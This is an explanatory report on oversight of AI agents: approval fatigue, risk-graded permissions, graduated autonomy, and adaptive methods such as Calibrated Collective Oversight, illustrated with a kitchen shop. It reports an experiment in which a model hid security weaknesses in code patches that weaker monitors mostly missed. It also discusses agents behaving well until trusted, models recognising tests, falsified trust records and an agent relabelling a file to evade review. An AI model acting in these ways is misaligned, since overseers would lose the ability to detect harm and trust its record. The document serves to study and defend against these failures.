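
The number of wrongful refunds the manager stops is

wrongful refunds the manager sees × share the manager catches.

Asking about more actions doesn't always prevent more harm. If the manager catches 75% at level 2, they stop six wrongful refunds. If the share drops to 40% at level 3, they stop only four. The stricter level would then take more of the manager's time and let through two more wrongful refunds. To stop more than at level 2, the manager would have to catch over 60% while reading ten times as many requests.

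### How approval habits change

People also respond to frequent permission requests by switching them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. If a company sets its agents to ask about everything, some users may turn the requests off entirely unless the company prevents them from changing the setting.

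Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. A summary of the study on jc-aiwiki gives a figure of over 40% for people with at least 750 sessions. The interruption rate also rose, from 5% to about 9%. Some experienced users may be watching the agent and stepping in instead of approving actions in advance. That isn't necessarily less oversight, but stepping in after an irreversible action is too late.

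Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, and people may be less careful than they say.

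About 77% of survey respondents also said they looked more closely when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. This favours asking for approval of a few consequential actions rather than every action. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. This matters for any organisation that plans to relax approvals as an agent proves reliable, because approvals from someone who has stopped reading the requests are weak evidence of the agent's reliability.

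Some approval requests don't give even a careful person enough information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request didn't make the effect clear. For example, a request to run a program called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it also approves whatever code is inside. People mostly report cases that went wrong, so the figures don't show how often automatic approval leads to damage. They do suggest that a shop's agent should ask the manager to approve "$310 to a card not used for this order" rather than "run refund tool".

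Automated review avoids fatigue but makes its own errors. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users mostly chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

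### The Governance Inversion Hypothesis

In *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, Frimpong (2026) proposes that growing regulatory pressure can make an organisation's governance of AI more visible while weakening the organisation's actual control over its systems. Frimpong separates governance formalisation (committees, policies, audits and reporting) from governance control (the ability to change or stop what a system does).

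At a bank that uses AI to decide on loans, the technology team runs the system, compliance staff interpret the regulations, lawyers handle liability, another team oversees the data, and managers act on the results. Each new requirement may add another group, until nobody clearly has the authority to intervene. Some groups may be symbolic, such as an ethics committee that can't veto anything. The bank may also depend on outside suppliers whose models it can't inspect, although it remains responsible for the loans. When something goes wrong, people who fear liability or are unsure of their powers may wait for someone else to act.

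Frimpong expects the effect to be strongest where systems are complex, suppliers control much of the technology and internal oversight is weak. The argument is theoretical. Frimpong draws on earlier research about organisations but doesn't test any of the six propositions, and says the argument is not a case against regulation.

Some of the evidence about agents is consistent with this hypothesis. Yan's participants had more formal rules than the people who approved every action, but they blocked less overreach and felt just as much in control. Default approval requests in Claude Code led many users to remove the requests altogether. These effects make the hypothesis more plausible, but they don't test its mechanisms, because they involve individuals answering prompts rather than committees, suppliers or divided authority. Frimpong also cites earlier work, co-written with Botchey, which found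 that many AI governance roles are advisory and short of resources. This shows that weak governance exists, but it doesn't show that adding governance caused the weakness. Organisations may also create more committees because their systems were already hard to control.

Several experiments contradict the broad claim that more governance reduces control. Voroshilov's protections ended the unlawful emails, Redpanda's enforced layers ended the failed trials, and the penalties tested by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reduced collusion. But all of these measures could block or punish an action, and Frimpong is mainly concerned with oversight that can do neither. A simulated firm with 38 staff also has few of the overlapping departments to which Frimpong attributes the loss of control. The experiments therefore do little to test the narrower claim that more governance reduces control in large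 organisations with weak internal authority.

That narrower claim may be true by definition. One proposition predicts inversion in organisations that have a lot of formal governance but no concentrated authority, and Frimpong lists weak ability to intervene as a sign of inversion. An organisation where nobody has the authority to stop a system will find it hard to stop one. A fair test would measure control separately, before and after the organisation adds a layer of oversight. The kitchen shop could hold a drill in which its agent appears to refund every order twice, and time how long staff take to halt it. If a clerk needed two minutes before the shop set up an AI committee and a day afterwards, control would have fallen even though the agent's permissions had stayed the same.

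## Setting severity by risk and adjusting it over time

One level of severity rarely suits all of an agent's work. Suppose the kitchen shop's agent answers questions about deliveries, issues refunds, and updates its suppliers' bank details. These invented figures show the weekly loss from each job, which is the harm plus the useful work lost.

| Job | Light rules | Medium rules | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
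| Delivery questions | $20 | $90 | $250 |
| Refunds | $300 | $120 | $260 |
| Suppliers' bank details | $900 | $400 | $60 |
| All three | $1,220 | $610 | $570 |

If the shop has to pick one level for everything, strict rules are best, with a loss of $570. If it picks a level for each job, the loss falls to $200. Much of the waste under uniform strict rules comes from customers waiting for a manager to approve a reply such as "your parcel arrives on Tuesday".

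An organisation can match severity to risk using a few fixed classes or a number that changes as the agent works. Fixed classes are easier to explain and audit, but they don't reflect how well the agent has performed.

### Legal classes and intended use

The EU's AI Act sorts systems mainly by intended use. It bans some uses, and most of its substantive duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a system can be high-risk either because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU laws already regulate, or because its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as the administration of justice or access to education and vocational training. In June 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

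Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but they aren't necessarily high-risk. The shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, even if its payment tool could send $40,000 to a stranger. If the shop opened a cookery school with vocational courses and used the same agent, with the same model and tools, to decide whom to admit, that use probably would be high-risk.

This sorting works best when somebody decides in advance what a system is for. A general-purpose agent can cross the boundary in an afternoon if a manager forwards it 60 course applications and asks for the best 20. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act tacitly assumes systems have clear limits at deployment and fairly stable risks, and that agents fit neither assumption well. The shop could make the boundary firmer by keeping its agent out of the applications until somebody has classified that use.

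### Classes based on shared governance

A report for the Australian government sorts systems by who governs the agents that interact. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish three tiers, which the shop might meet in these forms:

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Basis for trust | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs every agent | Knowing where each agent came from | The shop's refund and stock agents |
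| Federated | Several organisations accept common rules | A shared framework or a mediator | Sellers' agents in an online marketplace |
| Open | No central authority | Verification, or no trust at all | An unknown customer's AI assistant |

The tier depends on the minimum governance shared by any two interacting agents, so one poorly governed connection is enough to move the whole system to another tier. Reid and colleagues stress that an organisation enters a tier by choosing where to deploy an agent, not because of the agent's technical ability. Each tier adds risks to those of the previous one and leaves the organisation with less control over what happens.

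They also warn that a company may wrongly place a system in the singular tier because it expects to deal with human customers or suppliers. If a customer then lets an AI assistant handle a complaint, an agent that the company doesn't govern has joined the system. The company may be unable to tell who wrote an email, so it is safest to treat every incoming message as if it came from an unknown agent.

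Moving an agent to a more open tier is a reason to check its inputs more strictly, but the tier doesn't measure how much harm the agent could do. An internal agent that runs the payroll may need stricter rules than one that reads weather forecasts from the open internet. The shop therefore has to consider both what the agent can do and whom it deals with.

### Relaxing approval as an agent proves reliable

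Many developers and governments now favour graduated autonomy, in which an organisation relaxes its approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This reduces approval fatigue and saves people's attention for actions that are risky, sensitive or hard to reverse.

The organisation first needs a sound measure of reliability. Azevedo describes a trap called masking, in which good oversight hides a weak agent. Suppose the shop's agent gets 66.7% of its refunds right, and a clerk catches 70% of the errors before any money moves. The share of correct refunds that customers see is

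0.667 + 0.333 × 0.70 = 0.90.

A manager who looks only at the final results will think the agent is about 35% better than it is. If the manager then removes the clerk, the results fall back to 66.7%. The shop should therefore record what the agent proposed before any correction, and base its trust in the agent on those proposals.

Evidence of an agent's reliability also needs to expire, because models, customers and fraudsters change. In Azevedo's model, new results move the estimate towards the agent's true success rate, while the loss of old evidence moves it back towards a starting value. If new evidence arrives five times as fast as old evidence lapses, an agent that is right 80% of the time settles at an estimate of 67% with a starting value of zero, or 75% with a starting value of 50%. A cautious starting value therefore keeps the estimate too low for as long as old evidence lapses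 at that rate. If the shop stops checking results, the estimate drifts back to the starting value, and the agent has to show that it is reliable again to regain its freedom.

### A share of the work for each kind of task

Azevedo uses these estimates to set the delegation intensity, the share of each kind of task that the AI system may handle. Let a be this share, from 0 to 1, and p the agent's measured success rate before correction. The organisation first sets a ceiling, G(p), which never falls as p rises. Below that ceiling, the method looks for the smallest burden of governance that still delivers the required amount of correct work. The solution is

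a = min[G(p), c × p × √(p(1 − p))],

where c is a constant chosen to meet the delivery target. If c is 2 and the ceiling is high enough not to matter, the formula gives these shares:

| Success rate | Share of the work delegated |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.65 |
| 95% | 0.41 |
| 99% | 0.20 |

The agent would handle less of the work it does almost perfectly than of the work it gets wrong half the time. Azevedo attributes this to reviewers seldom finding errors in nearly perfect work. But that justifies reviewing the work less, not giving the agent less of it. The ceiling is a more sensible guide to severity because it rises with competence.

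The framework also includes a useful check on whether delegation can work at all. The smallest share of results that people must review is

(target − p) ÷ [(1 − p) × share of errors caught].

If the agent is right 55% of the time, reviewers catch 65% of errors and the target is 80% accuracy, they must review at least 85% of the results. A manager with time to review only half can't reach the target, however the shop divides the work. The shop would need a better agent, more reviewers or a different task.

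Another formula estimates how long the system can run before somebody has to intervene. It subtracts the required quality and an allowance for the complexity of the work from the highest quality the system can sustain, then divides the result by the rate at which quality declines. If the system can sustain 90% quality, the shop requires 80%, the allowance is 4 points and quality declines by 1 point a week, the answer is six weeks. This is an average, so the shop should check sooner. Azevedo supports the framework with simulations and one partly reconstructed workflow. An organisation would have to measure all these quantities for itself.

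### A setting that reacts to each mistake

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a method that changes severity after every task. In Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), the agent has several possible actions, each with a score for usefulness. One of them is a safe baseline, such as passing the case to a manager. A group of overseers, which can be weaker AI models or simple checks, also scores each action. The software adds up how far each overseer's score for an action differs, in either direction, from its score for the baseline. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

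usefulness − λ × total difference.

The number λ is the degree of conservatism. At zero, the overseers have no influence, and at a high enough value the software always picks the baseline. After each task, λ changes by this rule:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α).

The loss runs from 0 for no harm to 1 for a full failure, α is the average loss the organisation will accept, and η sets how strongly λ reacts.

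Suppose a refund has a usefulness of 1.0, asking the manager has a usefulness of 0.4, and the overseers' total difference is 1.5. If λ is 0.2, the refund scores 1.0 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.7, so the agent pays it. If the refund turns out to be wrongful, then with η = 0.3 and α = 0.05, λ rises by 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285, to 0.485. A similar refund now scores about 0.27, so the agent asks the manager instead. Each task without a loss lowers λ by 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015. After six such tasks, λ is 0.395, and the agent again pays similar refunds without asking.

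Those six tasks may provide no evidence about the agent. A task in which the agent asks the manager counts as a task without a loss, so λ falls even while the manager makes every decision. CCO restores the agent's freedom at a steady pace and removes it again if harm returns, whereas under graduated autonomy the agent would have to earn that freedom. CCO suits an organisation that can tolerate an occasional mistake.

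Overman and Bayati prove a limit on the average loss after n tasks:

average loss ≤ α + [(λ* − λ₀) ÷ η + 1] ÷ n,

where λ₀ is the starting value and λ* is the value at which the software always picks the baseline. If λ* is 1.5 and λ starts at zero, the limit for a 5% target is 11% after 100 tasks, 7% after 300 and 5.1% after 6,000. Starting at 1.5 instead lowers the limit after 300 tasks to 5.3%, which is a good argument for beginning with strict rules.

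The limit holds for any sequence of tasks, even one arranged by an adversary, but only if a baseline that causes no loss is always available. At least one overseer must also score every other action differently from the baseline, or no value of λ could rule that action out. The proof further assumes that the sets of situations and actions are finite and that the loss is measured exactly after each task.

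Delays in discovering mistakes weaken the guarantee but don't eliminate it. If the shop can take up to 30 tasks to discover a wrongful refund, the limit after 300 tasks rises from 7% to 17%. Random measurement errors also matter less as tasks accumulate. Consistently missing some wrongful refunds is worse. If the shop never discovers half of them, CCO may hold the known rate at 5% while the real rate is about 10%.

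### Results in software and games

Overman and Bayati tested CCO on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software problems with automatic tests. For each task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. The least thorough patch was the baseline. With 50% probability, the researchers secretly told the model to hide a security weakness in the most thorough patch. Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, scored each patch in ten separate runs after seeing it with four random files from the project.

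| Setting | Patches with a hidden weakness | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| CCO, 1% target | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| CCO, 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| CCO, 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| CCO, 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

CCO stayed close to its targets, but the overseers did little to separate good patches from bad ones. Random choice would have done almost as well. Using the most thorough patch on a random 9% of tasks and the baseline on the rest would also produce a 5% rate of hidden weaknesses and would solve about 13.5% of tasks. CCO solved 14.3%, or about two more tasks in 300. At the other targets, its advantage over random choice was between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points.

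The 5% target was also too lenient. Compared with always using the baseline, CCO solved seven more tasks but let through 15 patches with a hidden weakness. Few software companies would accept two security holes for each extra problem solved, so meeting the target doesn't make the results acceptable.

CCO's main advantage over a coin is that it adapts. When the probability of sabotage jumped from 20% to 80% partway through a run, CCO stayed within about 2 points of its target, while an adjustable majority vote among the overseers went far above it.

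The results were more encouraging in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures with labels for unethical choices. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4.5's violation rate fell from 21.5% without oversight to 12.7% with a 15% target, while its reward hardly changed, from 54.0 to 55.5. With a 5% target, violations fell to 6.2%, but the reward fell to 39.5, close to the 35.0 it earned by always taking the safest choice. Each figure is an average over ten runs of 100 steps. In this game, the point where stricter oversight stops being worth the lost reward probably lies between those two targets, unless violations are very harmful.

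### Blending an agent's advice with a standard rule

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) treats authority as the weight that an organisation gives to an AI system's recommendation. If the agent recommends ordering 400 kettles and the shop's standard formula gives 200, a weight of 0.25 means the shop orders 250. This works for quantities, such as stock or investments, but not for yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a refund, because paying half of a fraudulent refund is still a mistake.

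The weight depends partly on a measure called Belief-at-Risk:

Belief-at-Risk = uncertainty × (1 + recent change in beliefs) × expected harm.

Suppose the shop thinks there is a 10% chance of a wave of fraud, which would raise harm from the usual 1 unit to 10. If its beliefs are steady, its Belief-at-Risk is 0.89. New evidence then favors fraud over normal conditions by 70% to 30%. Bayes' rule multiplies each earlier probability by the new one, giving 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07 for fraud and 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27 for normal conditions. The chance of a fraud wave is now 0.07 ÷ (0.07 + 0.27), or about 21%, and Belief-at-Risk rises to 2.20.

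The policy subtracts a penalty equal to this score multiplied by the weight given to the AI and by a number the organisation chooses. Raising that number makes the policy more conservative without changing the agent. Dixon proves that a higher Belief-at-Risk never increases the AI's authority if nothing else in the calculation has the opposite effect. The agent also can't gain authority just by reporting more confidence, which avoids the weakness in Agentao's rule about confident replies.

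However, if the shop becomes 99% sure that a fraud wave is under way, its uncertainty almost disappears and Belief-at-Risk falls to about 0.80, lower than in normal times. The policy's separate penalty for operational risk may make up for this, but an organisation shouldn't use Belief-at-Risk alone as an alarm. Dixon says other risk measures could replace Belief-at-Risk.

In simulated financial markets, Dixon's policy did better than five simpler ones when the AI's quality was fragile, improving or high. When quality was persistently poor, a simpler rule that moved quickly back towards the standard recommendation did best. The comparison somewhat favours Dixon's policy, because the score penalises much the same things the policy is designed to avoid.

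### Quick to tighten, slow to relax

A single failure should usually change the setting more than a single success does. Suppose the shop doesn't know whether it has a good agent that fails 1% of the time or a bad one that fails 10% of the time. One failure multiplies the odds that the agent is bad by ten. One success lowers those odds by only about 9%, so it takes about 24 successes to cancel one failure, compared with 19 in the CCO example.

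*Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026) turns this into a rule for moving between levels. It is an individual draft with no official standing, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The levels for an agent's actions range from acting alone, through drafting for a person to confirm, to waiting for authorisation. When a check fails, the system must immediately move up one level for that kind of action. It may move down one level only after the pass rate has stayed above a threshold for a set number of rounds.

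Zagarella's reason is that missing a dangerous event is usually much worse than a period of extra checks. As with the enforcement pyramid, misconduct leads to stricter rules, but the agent has to earn looser ones through good results and can't just wait for them. The draft is unclear about when the rules tighten. In one place a single failure is enough, but in another they tighten when the pass rate falls below a lower threshold. One failure in 100 checks would meet the first condition but probably not the second.

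The difference matters because checks are sometimes wrong. Suppose the shop's agent is perfect, but its checks wrongly report a failure once in every 100 tasks. Each reported failure raises the level, and 100 clean tasks in a row lower it. On average, the level falls 0.58 times for every time it rises, so a perfect agent gradually ends up under the strictest rules. If 50 clean tasks in a row were enough to lower it, the level would fall 1.5 times for every rise. The shop needs to know how often its checks raise false alarms before it decides how many clean tasks to require.

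### Why waiting times prevent oscillation

A system that relaxes too soon can switch back and forth between levels. Suppose the shop moves from level 1 to level 2 after a wrongful refund. The manager now stops similar refunds, so the record shows no new ones, and the shop returns to level 1, where the agent makes the same mistake. Staff and agent have to keep adapting to new rules, and the shop learns little about how well either level works.

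One remedy is a gap between the threshold for tightening and the threshold for relaxing, with no change in between. Another is a minimum time at each level. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, borrows a formula from control theory for the average time between switches:

average time = ln(1 + h) ÷ (2 × f × m),

where h is the relative improvement that a new setting must show before the system switches to it, f is the rate at which old performance data lose their weight, and m is the number of settings. With five levels and data that lose 1% of their weight a day, a required improvement of 10% gives about one day between switches. Raising the requirement to 50% gives about four days.

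Late information can also cause swings. In a simple model that Goujon uses, corrections settle only if their net strength times the delay is less than π/2, or about 1.57. If the shop corrects half of any error per day, it has to learn of errors within about three days. If it learns of them after two weeks, it should correct no more than about 11% per day. Otherwise it will keep tightening the rules after the problem has passed.

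Goujon presents both formulas as rough guides because nobody has shown that AI agents meet the formulas' mathematical assumptions. The case for waiting before relaxing the rules doesn't depend on either formula. But the waiting time shouldn't apply to tightening them, because the shop would then have to keep a failing setting until the time ran out.

### An agent that waits to be trusted

Any system that gives an agent more freedom for a good record can reward one that behaves well only until it has that freedom. A fraudster who controls the agent's inputs could also build up its record by sending honest requests for months. Some models can recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a trial is weaker evidence than it seems.

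The basic form of CCO is very vulnerable to this because λ can fall without limit. With the settings in the refund example, 1,000 clean tasks lower λ by 15, and it then takes about 53 failures to raise it to its earlier level. The mathematical guarantee still holds, since 53 failures in 1,053 tasks is about 5%. In effect, a long clean run allows the agent to do more harm later. In the software test, Overman and Bayati stopped λ from falling below zero, which prevents this and leaves the guarantee intact.

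Even then, the method reacts only after the first failure, and the loss is capped at 1 however much money disappears. An agent that handles 500 refunds of $40 correctly and then sends $40,000 to a stranger has a failure rate of 0.2%. The shop can limit the damage by tracking trust separately for each kind of action, as both Azevedo and Zagarella do, so that an agent never gains permission to make large refunds by handling small ones well. It can also keep its ban on paying strangers in place however good the agent's record is.

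An attacker may find it easier to falsify the record than to earn a good one. Zagarella warns that fake passes would loosen the rules faster, and requires the system to treat every result in a damaged record as a failure. An attacker could also get an action assigned to a less risky class, much as agents in the POLIS experiment relabelled a file. The draft therefore recommends watching for unusual drops in the level required for similar actions.

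### Rare harms without warning

Feedback works poorly for very rare disasters. Suppose one supplier payment in 100,000 would cost the shop $2 million. The first 1,000 payments have a 99% chance of showing no sign of the danger, and by then any method that learns from results will have relaxed the rules. But the expected harm is still $20 per payment, more than twice the $9 of a clerk's time that the agent saves.

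Overman and Bayati acknowledge that CCO is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and say that it should work alongside monitoring of individual actions. For such cases, the shop has to set severity in advance, based on the size of the possible harm. Fixed classes are better than feedback here because feedback would adjust the severity only after a disaster had happened.

Near misses can provide some warning. If the software blocks an attempt to pay an unknown account, the shop loses no money but can still count the attempt as a failure when it adjusts the severity level. This helps only if smaller mistakes come before the large one. If a serious harm could happen without them, the shop has a reason to keep the approval rule, however good the record looks.

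### Who may change the setting

Even with an automatic method, people still have to choose the target for harm, the waiting time and the penalty for risk, and decide what counts as a failure. Raising CCO's target from 5% to 10% doubles the harm it permits in the long run, even though the agent's written rules stay the same. The shop should therefore control changes to these numbers as carefully as changes to the rules. The agent should have no access to them or to the record of its own results.

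Goujon's proposed division of responsibilities makes it harder to loosen rules than to tighten them. A new policy takes effect only after two people sign it, one responsible for the agent's objectives and the other for auditing its policies. Either of them alone can order an immediate restriction. Requiring two signatures also protects against a dishonest employee who can approve policies. The proposal is conceptual, and Goujon reports no tests of it.

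In the kitchen shop, the manager who answers the approval requests has the strongest reason to want fewer of them. The owner could require a second signature, perhaps from the bookkeeper, before the manager raises the $200 threshold. Any clerk could still lower it at once. But if relaxing a rule takes two people and tightening it takes only one, the rules will tend to become stricter over the years. The owner and the bookkeeper could prevent this by reviewing every emergency restriction within two weeks and recording why they kept or removed it.
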